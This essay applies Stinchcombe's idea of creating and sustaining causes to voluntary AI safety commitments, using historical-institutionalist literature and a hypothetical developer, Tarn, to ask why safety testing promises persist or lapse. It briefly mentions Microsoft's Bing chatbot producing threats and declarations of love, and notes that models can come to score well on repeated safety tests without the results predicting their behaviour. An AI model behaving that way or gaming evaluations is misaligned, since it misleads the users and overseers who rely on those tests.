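# Stinchcombe's creating and sustaining causes, and why AI safety commitments last or lapse

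## What did Stinchcombe claim, and what is an AI safety commitment?

Arthur Stinchcombe (1933–2018) was an American sociologist who wrote about organizations, law and economic life. In *Constructing Social Theories* (1968, reissued 1987), he separated two questions that people often treat as one, what brought a social pattern about and what keeps it going. A war, a scandal or a chance decision may start a pattern, and the pattern can persist long afterwards because it helps to produce the conditions for its own survival.

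AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to take or avoid certain actions for the sake of safety, when no law requires them to. Most date from 2023 or later. Many followed public alarm, a government summit or an embarrassing product failure. Some have lasted after those events had passed, while others have lapsed. Stinchcombe's distinction between creating and sustaining causes offers a way to investigate why.

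### One cause to start, another to continue

The argument stands in the third chapter of the book, in a part on what Stinchcombe called historicist explanation, which accounts for a present pattern by something that happened in the past and need not happen again. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen (2013) credits him with the point that the factors behind an institution's birth may not be the ones that reproduce it over time. Stinchcombe drew the idea as a chain:

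X → Y → D → Y → D → Y

Each arrow is a step forward in time. An event X, at the far left, brings about a social feature Y. Y produces a condition D, which produces Y again in the next period, and the cycle repeats without X. According to Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, Stinchcombe called this a "self-replicating causal structure". The shorter term "self-replicating loop" means the same. X is the creating cause, and the loop between Y and D is the sustaining cause.

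Suppose, for example, that roadworks close a pavement for a week, and people walking to the station cut across a lawn instead, wearing a bare track by the weekend. When the pavement reopens, the track is no shorter, but newcomers take it because it is dry, easy to see and plainly leads to the station. Their feet stop the grass from growing back. A year later, most of the people using the track have never heard of the roadworks. Here the roadworks are X, the habit of crossing the lawn is Y, and the bare track is D.

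The chain need not run forever. Stinchcombe's chapter ends with a technical appendix on loops in linear graphs, and the simplest linear case gives the exact condition for the chain to last. Suppose each unit of Y produces *a* units of D, and each unit of D produces *b* units of Y in the next round. Each full turn of the loop then multiplies Y by *a* × *b*. If the product is 1, Y holds steady without further help from X. If it is 0.5, only an eighth of the original Y remains after three turns, and the effect of X dies away even though the loop exists. On the lawn, this happens when the grass grows back faster than the remaining walkers can wear it down.

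Loops can also end by chance. Collier and Munck take up the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's argument that even if a pattern is very likely to reproduce itself at each step, the odds of an unbroken run fall quickly as the steps add up. If a pattern has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, and the periods are independent, it has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. So a feature can lapse because it fails to renew itself once, without any new opponent or dramatic reversal.

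The difference between creating and sustaining causes matters in practice because the people who create an institution sometimes end up opposing it. Thelen (1999), in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, gives the example of job classifications in American industry. Employers imposed them on unions to control labor. The unions could not get rid of the system, so they attached rules to the classifications and gradually turned it into a means of union control. By the time Thelen wrote, employers were attacking the system and unions were defending it, so the employers' original motive did not explain its survival.

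The force of the initial event is also a poor guide to how long its effects last. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, summarize Sidney Tarrow's comparison of the protests around 1968 in France, Italy and the United States. The upheaval was most explosive in France, but a conservative reaction then reversed most of the changes. The milder upheavals in Italy and the United States produced more lasting change. Three countries are too few to establish a rule, but they are evidence against the idea that a bigger shock necessarily has longer-lasting effects.

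### Constant causes and functions

A pattern can also last simply because its original cause is still there. Stinchcombe called this a constant cause. It acts anew in every period, and the pattern lasts only as long as the cause does. If the council had never reopened the pavement, people would still cross the lawn each morning for the same reason they did on the first. Someone who passes by once a year could not tell whether people cross because of the loop or because the pavement is still closed.

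Because of that resemblance, Collier and Munck treat constant causes as a rival explanation to any claim that a past event left a self-sustaining legacy. They illustrate this with strikes in Latin America. One account traces differences in the militancy of labor movements to the period when each state first made a sustained attempt to legalize and shape its unions. But workers in isolated export enclaves, such as mines and oilfields, tended to strike often, and in some countries these enclaves made up a large part of the export economy. Where the mines stayed open for decades, some of the continuity in strikes may have come from the mines, regardless of what a government had once done to the unions. Both explanations can be partly right.

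A functional explanation instead accounts for a feature by what it does. Usually, people are trying to keep something steady, a disturbance keeps upsetting it, and some activity restores it. People do more of the activity as the disturbance grows, and it dwindles once the disturbance stops. In a variant of the lawn example, the pavement takes a long detour and the walkers have a train to catch. They cross the grass because it gets them to the platform on time. If someone fences off the track, they will find another short cut or buy bicycles, since anything that saves the same minutes will serve. In Stinchcombe's loop, by contrast, this particular track persists even if it is no better than the alternatives.

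The feedback also runs in opposite directions. In a functional explanation, the activity reduces the pressure that caused it, as a heater switches itself off by warming the room. In the historicist loop, Y and D increase each other. A functional explanation therefore includes something like a constant cause, a recurring disturbance without which nothing would sustain the activity.

Stinchcombe thought these kinds of explanation could be combined, and one of the book's headings is "Institutional and Functional Historicism". A continuing need may explain why a short cut exists, while long-forgotten roadworks explain why it runs past the oak rather than the pond. Rules that are both useful and old are likely to have the same mixture of causes.

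### What historical institutionalism made of the idea

Historical institutionalists, social scientists who explain institutions by the timing and order of past events, needed something like this loop. In 1967 Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan had argued that a few major conflicts, such as church against state or owners against workers, shaped European party systems at turning points they called critical junctures, and that the results then stayed frozen for decades. The metaphor of freezing doesn't explain what kept them in place. Collier and Munck call the notion "somewhat vague" and credit Stinchcombe with specifying, in 1968, the causal structure that reproduces an outcome over time. In *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, Collier and Collier (1991) built this into a general framework. They asked scholars to identify how a legacy arises and, separately, how it reproduces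 itself; to test it against rival explanations, including Stinchcombe's constant causes; and to expect every legacy to end eventually.

Their account of Mexico, as Thelen retells it, illustrates what the abstract letters stand for. The governing party, the PRI, had mobilized labor and then used state resources to keep the unions loyal. This patronage reached ordinary workers, who might owe their jobs to the party and so had a material stake in the arrangement. Economic crisis later interfered with the party's use of state resources, and its dominance weakened. An observer who knew what sustained the arrangement could see where it was vulnerable, which the history of its founding would not have shown.

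Scholars have disagreed about how strongly such loops determine later outcomes. Economists in the 1980s developed the related idea of path dependence, in which an early event makes some later outcomes much more likely by starting a self-reinforcing process. The sociologist James Mahoney went further in *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000), reserving the term for sequences in which contingent events start patterns with "deterministic properties" (quoted at length in Understanding Society's *Path dependency and contingency*, 2012). Collier and Munck are more cautious, and Lieberson's arithmetic supports their view that a loop can sustain a pattern for a long time without making it inevitable.

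Thelen had a different complaint. She observed that many authors cited Stinchcombe on sunk costs and vested interests without going further, and she argued that the concepts "need to be applied, not just invoked". An analyst has to establish who is invested in an arrangement, how that investment renews itself, and perhaps what keeps out those who are not invested. She also distrusted the language of freezing, because a party or union with roots in the nineteenth century could survive into the twentieth only by adapting, often a great deal.

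### What AI developers promise

This literature grew up around parties, unions, churches and states, and this report extends it to AI developers. Scholars of critical junctures mostly study transformations of whole societies, and they prefer to have decades of hindsight. In the 2017 symposium that Collier and Munck edited, two contributors thought it still too early to say whether Latin America's market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s had left a lasting legacy. A corporate policy from 2023 is very small and very recent by that standard. But Stinchcombe's diagram requires no minimum size for Y or minimum number of years, only a succession of periods in which Y either recurs or fails to. For a company's promise, a sensible period is the interval between occasions on which the company could easily drop it, such as a revision of the policy or the launch of a new model.

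The companies discussed here train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which run chatbots and software agents that write programs and operate computers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are prominent examples, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have also made safety commitments. These commitments fall into roughly three types.

The most elaborate kind of commitment is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will test its strongest models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and how it will act on the results. Typically, the company commits that if tests show a model has a certain ability, it will not release that model, or will not train a stronger one, until it has certain safeguards in place. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness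 Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Companies have also made joint pledges to governments. In July 2023, seven companies made pledges at the White House that included having their models tested inside and outside the company before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish their own safety frameworks. Such a pledge can be the creating cause of a further commitment, so a framework that a company wrote to honor the Seoul pledge has a different creating cause from one a company wrote before anybody asked.

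Companies also adopt restrictions after something has gone wrong. In February 2023 Microsoft capped each conversation with its new Bing chatbot at five exchanges, after users had published long conversations in which the chatbot produced threats and declarations of love. The creating cause here is an incident with a known date, which makes the restriction easier to study than a framework, which usually arises from a mix of expert warnings, concern for reputation and expected regulation.

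Even when a clear incident led to a commitment, the two need separate names. Collier and Munck warn against calling the attacks of September 11, 2001 a critical juncture, because the attacks were the shock and the juncture was the change in American law that followed. The distinction matters because a shock may not produce any institution. In Collier and Collier's analysis of Latin American labor politics, for example, the Great Depression itself played no direct part. A list of AI commitments that began with incidents omits the incidents after which companies promised nothing.

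A promise counts as an AI safety commitment only if the law does not require the promised behavior. If a legislature later requires it, the company may behave just as before, but the law may now be sustaining that behavior, as a constant cause for as long as somebody enforces it.

### Document, clause and practice

A commitment can last at one level and fail at another. The document lasts if the company still publishes it and still treats it as policy. A clause lasts if the promise it makes keeps its force. A company can end a clause by deleting it, or weaken it by changing "will" to "may", raising the threshold at which the duty begins, or adding an exception for what competitors do. The practice lasts if the company does what it said it would do.

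These levels often change independently of one another. Anthropic still has its policy but has dropped the clause in which it promised to pause training. A company can also keep displaying a clause unchanged while ignoring it in practice, which sociologists of organizations call decoupling. Conversely, engineers may keep running a test after the promise to run it has disappeared from the policy, simply because the tools exist and using them is somebody's job.

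A text that has little influence on practice can still become useful later. Thelen recounts Paul Pierson's study of Article 119 of the Treaty of Rome, a provision on gender equality that European governments had adopted largely as a symbol and that had little effect for a long time. Women's groups later used it to win gains at the European level that they had not been able to win at home. Others, perhaps a regulator, a court or the company's own staff, could in principle make similar use of an AI company's neglected clause, as long as it has not been removed.

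Anyone applying Stinchcombe's diagram has to fix Y before looking for D. If outsiders expect every serious developer to have a safety framework, and would notice at once if one disappeared, that expectation could sustain the document for years without helping to sustain an expensive clause inside it. A testing team that the company hired to carry out the promise, and that now argues for keeping it, might sustain the practice instead. Thelen's point about adaptation applies here too. A framework that the company has revised several times may be healthier than one it has left untouched, or it may be weaker with every version, and only comparing the clauses can show which.

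Some levels are easier to check than others. Anyone can check whether a document exists, and a patient reader can compare two versions to see which promises have changed. Practice mostly takes place inside the company, so outsiders depend on the company's own reports, leaks, or testers the company has chosen to admit.

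## How does a commitment come to reproduce itself?

Stinchcombe's diagram does not specify what D is, and the bare track on the lawn and the patronage jobs in Mexico have little in common. In 2000 Mahoney sorted the possibilities into four kinds of explanation: utilitarian, functional, power and legitimation. Thelen credits Mahoney with clarifying the subject and sees Stinchcombe's distinction behind his approach.

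It matters which kind of mechanism sustains a commitment, because each kind fails in its own way. The sociologist Jürgen Beyer, in *Pfadabhängigkeit ist nicht gleich Pfadabhängigkeit!* (2005) ("not all path dependence is alike"), complained that calling an institution "path dependent" explains little about why it is stable. Knowing the mechanism also gives some idea of how the institution might end.

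The four are easier to compare with an example. Suppose a company called Tarn releases a chatbot that gives a user working advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. The newspapers find out, and Tarn promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for such advice before release. X is the incident, Y is the promise being in force and honored, and a period runs from one model release to the next. By the fourth release nobody mentions the incident any more, and the question is why Tarn would still send its model to the laboratory.

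### When leaving costs more than staying

In a utilitarian explanation, people keep an institution because they would be worse off leaving it, whatever they think of it. At Tarn, D is what remains from the first round of testing. To keep its promise, Tarn negotiates a contract with the laboratory, writes software that gives the testers safe access to an unreleased model, and publishes a report. At the next release the contract and software already exist, so the second test is cheaper. Some customers have read the report and ask for a new one. Tarn calculates that skipping the test would save a little money but lose a few customers, so it tests again. The second test improves the software and gets more customers used to asking for a report.

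Economists call the strong form of this process increasing returns, in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) brought the idea into political science and illustrated it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the second draw is two in three, and after two reds it is three in four. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, a further draw shifts the proportions by less than one percentage point. The proportions settle, but nobody could have predicted where, and a second run would probably settle somewhere else.

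The economist W. Brian Arthur, whose work Pierson drew on, identified four conditions that produce increasing returns in technology. Tarn's testing could have all of them. Set-up costs are high, so the average cost per release falls as more releases are tested. Staff get better at the work by doing it. If other developers use the same laboratory, customers can compare the results, which makes each report more useful. People who expect outside testing to last prepare for it, and their preparations help it to last. Arthur also pointed out that increasing returns can lead people to settle on an option that is worse in the long run than one they passed over. A promise may therefore become very hard to dislodge even if the test it requires is rather poor.

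The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example, though critics call his history of it a fable. As Beyer retells it, the designers arranged the letters by trial and error so that the metal arms of early typewriters would jam less often. Typists using QWERTY machines then won speed contests, mainly because they had learned to type with all ten fingers, and typing courses spread the layout further. Later machines had no arms to jam, but by then typists had learned QWERTY, and learning another layout would have taken time and caused errors. David gave three reasons why the layout lasted: production became cheaper with scale, the machine and the typist's training had to match, and the investment in learning was hard to undo.

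This may apply only partly to promises. Pierson thinks that institutions in general meet Arthur's conditions, and that the process is even stronger in politics than in markets because politics has short time horizons and rules that favor the status quo. Beyer cites a narrower view from Helmut Leipold, who expects increasing returns only where a rule needs no policing because nobody gains by breaking it, as with a common language or driving on the right. Where people can profit from breaking a rule and somebody has to watch them, Leipold does not expect the rule to sustain itself. Tarn could release its models three weeks sooner by skipping the test, so its promise looks more like Leipold's second case. For a utilitarian loop to sustain the promise, something like the customers' demand for reports has to make skipping the test expensive.

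Such a loop breaks when the costs and benefits change. A rival may start releasing faster, so that a three-week delay loses Tarn a market instead of merely inconveniencing it. Expectations can also change. Beyer notes that when compact discs appeared, their advantages over vinyl records were not clear-cut, but the music industry left no doubt that it would stick with them, and the belief that they would become the standard helped to make them the standard. If Tarn's customers come to think that outside testing is on its way out, they will stop asking for reports, and everyone will have less to lose by leaving.

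### Sunk costs

Stinchcombe treated sunk costs separately in his chapter on historicist explanation. Money already spent can't be recovered, so a sensible manager compares only what each option will cost from now on. The organization has already paid for the existing arrangement's equipment and training, but would still have to pay for those of any replacement.

Suppose outside testing costs Tarn $10 million to set up and $2 million per release, while an equally good in-house laboratory would cost $6 million to set up and $1 million per release. Starting from nothing, four releases would cost $18 million with outside testing and $10 million in-house. But once Tarn has paid to set up outside testing, four more releases will cost $8 million if it stays and $10 million if it switches. So it stays with an arrangement it would not choose if it were starting today. Over ten more releases, staying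 would cost $20 million and switching $16 million, so managers who plan that far ahead should switch. The effect of a sunk cost therefore depends partly on how far ahead people plan.

The same figures show that sunk costs protect the outside laboratory against another way of testing but not against a decision to stop testing, since not testing costs nothing to set up and nothing per release. This limit matters a good deal for safety promises, because past spending can explain why Tarn tests in this particular way, but some other cause has to explain why it tests at all.

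The effect of past investment also fades. Beyer recounts a case, again from David, in which American farmers adopted mechanical harvesters much earlier than English farmers, although England had started with the technical lead. English farmers had to plow their long-cultivated soil deeply, and the furrows got in the way of the machines. The economist Kenneth Arrow took this as proof that the past can constrain the present without any increasing returns, merely because people cannot easily undo what they have done. But nothing about the furrows renewed the obstacle, and once better machines could handle them, the difference between the two countries disappeared. Similarly, a laboratory that Tarn equipped to question a chatbot may be of little use for testing a software agent that operates a computer by itself. For sunk costs to form a loop, each round of testing has to include some new investment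 that the next round can use.

### When other things come to depend on it

In a functional explanation, an institution survives because other parts of a larger system rely on it. For Tarn, D is the routines that others have built around the test. An insurer starts using the laboratory's report to set Tarn's premium. The sales department attaches the report to contracts with hospitals, and the security team plans its own checks for the weeks when the model is away. None of them was involved in the original promise, but they all need the report at the next release, so the test goes ahead. Because it has now gone ahead twice, a few more departments feel safe relying on it.

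Mahoney's version differs from an ordinary functional explanation because it allows for an accident at the start. His example is Immanuel Wallerstein's theory of the capitalist world economy, in which European and Chinese forms of capitalism might each have served the same function, and the European one prevailed largely by chance. Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, suspects that the strongest reinforcement comes from sets of institutions that fit together, more than from any single rule.

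Mahoney rated this mechanism the most stable of the four and thought that it typically ended only when an outside shock changed what the system needed. Beyer disagreed, giving the counterexample of a well in dry country. People depend on it completely, but by drawing water they may lower the water table until the well runs dry. Tarn's test could fail in the same way. Engineers who see the same questions at every release may learn, without meaning to cheat, to build models that do well on them. The reports would still look reassuring but would no longer predict how a model behaves, and the insurer would eventually notice. Someone might also offer the insurer an automated test that takes an afternoon. Once the insurer no longer needs the report, the sales department may have trouble persuading hospitals to care about it. The dependence that made the test hard to remove can then disappear quickly,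 since each user had relied partly on the others.

### When it strengthens its defenders

Power explanations start from the fact that institutions benefit some people more than others. D is whatever supporters gain from the institution that they can use to defend it. To carry out the promise, Tarn creates a testing office with eight staff and gives its head a seat at the meeting that approves releases. At the next review, a product manager proposes dropping the test. The head of testing has the data, the seat and a strong interest in the outcome, so the proposal fails, and the office gains two more staff and a larger budget. Although most managers might have preferred a faster release, the promise survives because the people who care most about it now have the means to protect it.

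Mahoney's example is William Roy's history of the American corporation. Around 1830 a series of accidents put state-owned enterprises on the defensive and gave private companies an opening. The new class of private entrepreneurs then used its growing power to promote private enterprise, which entrenched a tendency that had begun by accident.

This loop can fail because it depends on people acting. *The Development of Political Institutions* points out that those who gain from an arrangement have a motive to defend it, but may not do so, or may try and fail. Thelen had already argued that stability "may have to be sustained politically". If the head of testing contests the wrong issue, or is on leave during the review, the promise can lapse.

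The loop also breaks when power shifts, either because leaders change or because opponents grow stronger. At Tarn, the chief executive might leave, or a new product might bring in most of the revenue and give its managers more influence. Opponents who are too weak to abolish a rule can instead add new rules on top of it, which Thelen calls layering. The product manager might leave the testing clause alone and propose an exemption for models that differ only slightly from one the laboratory has already tested. If Tarn then releases its models in small steps, nearly all of them will qualify. The other slow route Thelen describes is conversion, in which people redirect an institution to new purposes, as would happen if the testing office ended up producing brochures.

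Stinchcombe's own account of institutions addresses how a commitment can survive when people retire, resign and die, a problem that budgets and seats don't solve. He argued that when people with power are committed to a value, they can pass the commitment on by choosing successors who share it and by training them. Here D is a person, the head of testing, who hires deputies who believe in outside tests, teaches them how to argue for them, and recommends one of them for the post on leaving. The new head hires in the same way. After several rounds, the office is as committed as ever, even if everyone who remembers the incident has left.

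A commitment of this sort can survive a change in incentives that would break a utilitarian loop, since the successor wants the test even when it no longer benefits the company. It is vulnerable when a successor is appointed, because a board or a new owner may fill the post from outside. Even an insider may not share the commitment, since an ambitious deputy can learn to say the right things about testing without believing them. Growth is also a threat, because a company that doubles its staff every year will have far more newcomers than one office can train.

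### When precedent makes it seem right

Mahoney's last mechanism works through what people regard as appropriate. D is the shared belief that this is how a responsible company behaves. The first test at Tarn sets a standard. When the next team plans a release, it copies the previous plan, including the test, and only someone who wants to leave the test out has to explain why. The team runs the test because it seems right, and doing so slightly strengthens the precedent.

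It is less obvious why a precedent should convince the people it burdens. *The Development of Political Institutions* finds Mahoney's brief account incomplete on this point and turns to the political theorist David Beetham, who argued that an institution can generate evidence for its own legitimacy, partly through public acts of consent. When people go along with an arrangement, they bind themselves to some extent and influence others, even if they acted out of fear or self-interest. Suppose Tarn's chief executive tells a parliamentary committee that no responsible developer would release an untested model. Even if the aim was only to get through the hearing, Tarn's engineers can now quote the statement back, and applicants who liked it come to work there.

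Mahoney used Karen Orren's study of American labor law to show how legitimacy can keep rules in place without much support from the elite. The young United States adopted English rules that treated workers as servants of a master, although these no longer suited the elite's fairly liberal outlook. The courts still applied them strictly for more than a century, because they were the law and nobody questioned their validity. The courts abandoned the rules only in the 1930s, when the growing importance of collective bargaining had made them plainly impractical.

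Rules that rest on legitimacy can fail as these did, when they conflict too openly with what people need to get done. They can also fail when people begin to see them as a choice. Beyer draws here on the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, for whom people who were there when a practice began know that somebody invented it, while later generations take it for granted. An engineer who joined Tarn after the incident may assume that every model spends three weeks at a laboratory. If a colleague then explains that Tarn settled on three weeks because the laboratory had a gap in its calendar, the rule loses some of its authority. On this account, forgetting the creating cause can help a commitment last. But it could just as well hurt, because a newcomer who has never heard of the pathogen advice has one less reason to accept the delay.

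### Traits that date from the founding

An event can have lasting consequences without a loop. Mahoney distinguished the self-reinforcing sequences described so far from reactive sequences, in which each event provokes a different one. His example, from the historian Jack Goldstone, is the chain of events that led to the steam engine. England was cold and short of wood, so people burned coal. They exhausted the coal near the surface and dug deeper, the mines flooded, and in 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump out the water. Beyer doubts that each step followed as inevitably as this explanation requires, but the distinction is still useful for corporate promises. An incident may lead a company to make a promise, customers may complain about the delays that result, and the company may respond by adopting a looser policy. The incident has then shaped the policy, but the promise has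 not reproduced itself.

In a 1965 essay on why organizations of the same type resemble one another, Stinchcombe had taken a different approach to how the past persists. A version of the essay appears in his selected papers as *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986, online 2010). He argued that the organizations people can invent at a given time depend on the social techniques available to them. Organizations of a certain type therefore tend to appear in a burst, when they first become possible, and then keep the basic structure of that period.

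Stinchcombe's example is urban building. The industry's specialized crafts, subcontractors and trade unions took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution, when towns were dense enough, the law enforced contracts, and free wage laborers could move from job to job. Much of that structure survives. American university fraternities also fit the pattern. They arose in three waves between the 1840s and 1920, and those from each wave still have features of the period when they were founded. Michael Hannan, Diane Burton and James Baron later applied the idea to single firms, following young companies in Silicon Valley. They found that the patterns a founder set continued to affect a company even after the founder had left.

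An observer can predict traits from the founding period, but the period does not explain why they persist. Stinchcombe argued that the building industry keeps its craft form because the form still suits the work and because tradition and vested interests protect it. The first reason is close to a constant cause, and the second covers several of the loops above.

The argument is a reason for caution in interpreting similarities between AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks within nine months of one another, when people had particular dangers in mind and particular kinds of test available. If the frameworks resemble one another, the timing may explain it better than anything that happened at one of the companies. It would also be unsurprising if the frameworks left out dangers that nobody could yet test for, and if those gaps lasted as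 long as the promises.

### A numerical illustration

Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) complained that organization researchers mostly use path dependence as a metaphor, without indicators for checking whether it is present. A small model can show what a loop would have to do for a commitment to reproduce itself, though it cannot supply those indicators. The figures below are invented and describe no real company.

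Let S be the support for Tarn's promise inside the company. S is 0.8 if the promise was in force in the last period and 0.2 if it was not. This dependence on the last period is the loop, and any of the mechanisms above could produce it. The promise is in force whenever S + pressure − cost is at least 0.5, where pressure is the pressure from an incident and cost is the competitive cost of keeping the promise.

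| Period | S | Incident pressure | Competitive cost | Total | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the incident | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| 2. The incident | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 3. The pressure has gone | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 4. A rival releases faster | 0.8 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.45 | No |
| 5. The rival gives up | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | No |

Periods 1, 3 and 5 have identical outside conditions, with no pressure and no cost. Of the three, the promise is in force only in period 3, because it was already in force in period 2. So we can't predict whether Tarn keeps the promise from its current circumstances alone.

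The timing of pressure and challenges also matters. In period 4 the total falls short by 0.05, so renewed pressure of just 0.05 would have saved the promise. A period later, even with the rival gone, restoring it would take pressure of 0.3, six times as much. If the rival's challenge had come in the same period as the incident, the total would have been 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.25, and Tarn would never have made the promise.

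With S at 0.8, the promise survives any cost up to 0.3, however long it has been in force. Some loops grow stronger over time. In *A theory of endogenous institutional change*, Greif and Laitin (2004) call an institution reinforcing when the behavior it produces widens the range of situations in which the institution holds. If S rises by 0.1 with each further period in force, it reaches 0.9 in period 4. The rival's challenge then leaves a total of 0.55, and the promise survives. The same challenge one period earlier would have ended it. A commitment of this kind is fragile at first and becomes less fragile with each period without a challenge.

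Rixen and Viola (2009), in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, distinguish self-enforcing institutions, which merely hold steady, from self-reinforcing ones, which grow more stable through their own operation. They reserve "path dependence" for the self-reinforcing kind. They also describe self-undermining institutions, which yield less each round until people stop cooperating.

A weak loop, in which each round preserves only part of the support from the round before, produces that kind of decline. If each round preserves half, about 6 percent of the support that the incident created is left after four rounds. If each round preserves 90 percent, about 66 percent is left, which an observer could easily mistake for stability.

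The decline can be hard for outsiders to see, because the promise stays in force while support for it gradually falls. In Tarn's case the loop added 0.6 to a base of 0.2. If 90 percent of that addition remains after each round, S starts at 0.8 when the pressure ends and then falls to 0.74, 0.69 and so on. Tarn honors the promise for seven releases and drops it at the eighth, when S reaches 0.49, although no rival has appeared and nobody has campaigned against it. A competitive cost of 0.05 would have been enough to end the promise at the seventh release, compared with more than 0.3 at the first.

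## How can a self-sustaining commitment be told from one still under pressure?

Suppose Tarn has now sent four models in a row to the outside laboratory, and newspapers stopped covering the pathogen story two releases ago. The promise may now sustain itself, but Tarn would have the same record if it were still under pressure, or if nobody there had thought about the promise since the incident.

### Four explanations for one record

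Perhaps the original pressure never ended. Newspapers have stopped covering the story, but the parliamentary committee that questioned Tarn's chief executive may still write every spring to ask about the tests. Those letters would be a constant cause in Stinchcombe's sense, and the promise would last as long as they kept coming.

A new outside pressure may have replaced the old one. After losses in an unrelated industry, an insurer might demand outside testing from every technology company it covers. Tarn would then have to test its models even if it had never promised to.

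A promise may also last because nobody has had a reason to revise it. Greif and Laitin give three reasons why people keep following an old rule after conditions have shifted a little. First, people know only some of the conditions that made the rule sensible, so they assume nothing has changed while everyone else behaves as before. Second, attention is scarce, and anyone who does notice a change may gain nothing by mentioning it. Third, even people who would all prefer a different rule may fail to agree on one, or may each leave it to someone else to organize the change. At Tarn, the test might stay in the release plan because removing it would require a meeting.

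The last possibility is a self-replicating loop, in which the promise produces the condition that keeps it in force, through any of the mechanisms Mahoney distinguished.

A loop is easy to confuse with a new outside pressure, because many of the conditions that could sustain a promise lie outside the company. Rixen and Viola's definition of path dependence helps separate the two. The process must reinforce itself and also be endogenous, meaning that its own earlier stages limit later choices. They object to Douglass North's broader usage, which traces path dependence partly to transaction costs and people's limited rationality, because these often have nothing to do with the institution in question. By this standard, the test is whether D would exist if Tarn had never made the promise, regardless of whether D is inside or outside Tarn. An insurer that learned to ask for tests by reading Tarn's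 reports is part of a loop, unlike one that got the idea elsewhere. Inertia also fails the standard, because managers are short of attention whatever their company has promised.

Some cases remain mixed. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, recount Alan Jacobs's study of Social Security, the American public pension. President Roosevelt financed it from contributions so that politicians could not expand it recklessly to please populists. Long after the populist threat had waned, the same provisions protected the program from conservatives who wanted to cut it. New coalitions now sustained the rule, but its design had helped them defend it.

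### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions once something changes. Most companies sooner or later go through all three of the changes in the table.

| Why the promise is still there | People forget the incident | The promise becomes costly | Its supporters leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original pressure never ended | Lapses if the pressure came from memory of the incident | Lasts while the pressure outweighs the cost; returns if the cost falls again | Lasts, because their successors face the same pressure |
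| A new pressure replaced it | Lasts | Lasts while the new pressure outweighs the cost; returns if the cost falls again | Lasts, because their successors face the same pressure |
| Nobody has had reason to revise it | Lasts | Lapses at the first serious review, with little resistance | Lasts until a newcomer questions it |
| It reproduces itself | Lasts | Lasts up to a limit; if it lapses, it stays lapsed when the cost falls | Depends on what D is |

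Whether a commitment survives after people forget the incident is the least useful test for telling the four explanations apart, although people often cite survival as proof that the commitment has become self-sustaining. Three of the explanations predict that it will survive, and so does the first if the pressure came from a standing committee rather than from memory of the incident.

We learn much more when a promise becomes harder to keep. This separates inertia from a loop, because a promise that rests on inertia has never had to survive a serious proposal to drop it. The number of challenges a promise has survived therefore matters as well as its age. If Tarn's promise were four years old and nobody had ever questioned it, we would have less evidence of a loop than if it were one year old and had survived a determined attempt to remove it.

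A lapse can also show whether outside pressure was still sustaining a commitment. In the numerical example above, Tarn dropped its promise when a rival released faster, and did not renew it after the rival gave up. Continuing outside pressure would have brought the promise back, because it would again have outweighed the drawbacks of keeping it.

### Testing Tarn's promise

To apply these predictions, suppose that journalists found the same dangerous advice in the chatbots of two other companies, Marl and Brack. Brack made the same promise as Tarn, but Marl's board rejected it by four votes to three. Tarn and Marl sell to hospitals, while Brack sells only to consumers. After Tarn's second report, hospitals began asking it for a new report at every release. An analyst suspects that this demand is D.

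The dates offer a quick check. The hospitals' requests must come after the promise, or the promise cannot have caused them. They must also begin before the original pressure ends. If they began in the spring and the parliamentary committee closed its inquiry that autumn, there was no gap. If they began a year after the inquiry closed, something else must have sustained the promise in between. Dates can only rule out a supposed D, since an insurer's demand that arrived the same spring would fit them equally well.

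Marl is especially useful to compare with Tarn and Brack because it nearly made the promise. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, calls cases where people considered a proposed change and narrowly rejected it near misses, and values them as negative cases. Suppose that three years later Marl does no outside testing and the hospitals do not ask it for reports. That would suggest that hospitals ask Tarn for reports because Tarn taught them to expect one, not because they have become more careful about every supplier. The same explanation fits Brack, which had no hospital customers and dropped its promise at the first release after the inquiry closed.

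Capoccia also relays a warning that cases sharing a shock may already have differed before it, and that the earlier difference may explain what followed. Tarn, for example, may have had more cautious engineers all along. Marl's narrow vote makes a large difference between the companies less likely but doesn't rule it out. Companies also influence one another. If the hospitals liked Tarn's reports enough to ask Marl for similar ones, Marl would start testing too, and a loop that began at Tarn would look like general outside pressure. The analyst would then need to know which company the hospitals asked first.

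The most direct test is to see what happens when D disappears. Thelen compared two parties that dominated their countries after the Second World War. Sweden's Social Democrats had built their support mainly on their program, so losing the 1976 election did not remove D, and the party system absorbed the defeat. Italy's Christian Democrats depended on patronage funded by the state. Defeat cut them off from those resources, which removed D, and a major reconfiguration of Italian politics quickly followed.

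Now suppose Tarn sells its hospital business. It still sends the next model to the laboratory, but this is weak evidence, because perhaps nobody reviewed the plan. At the following release a rival is ahead, a manager proposes skipping the test, and the meeting agrees within ten minutes. The analyst should expect this if the hospitals' demand sustained the promise. If the head of testing had fought the proposal and won, either the analyst had picked the wrong D or the promise had two Ds, each strong enough to sustain it alone. So removing D is a good test only when a real occasion to drop the promise follows. Outsiders can seldom arrange either event, so they usually have to wait for both to happen.

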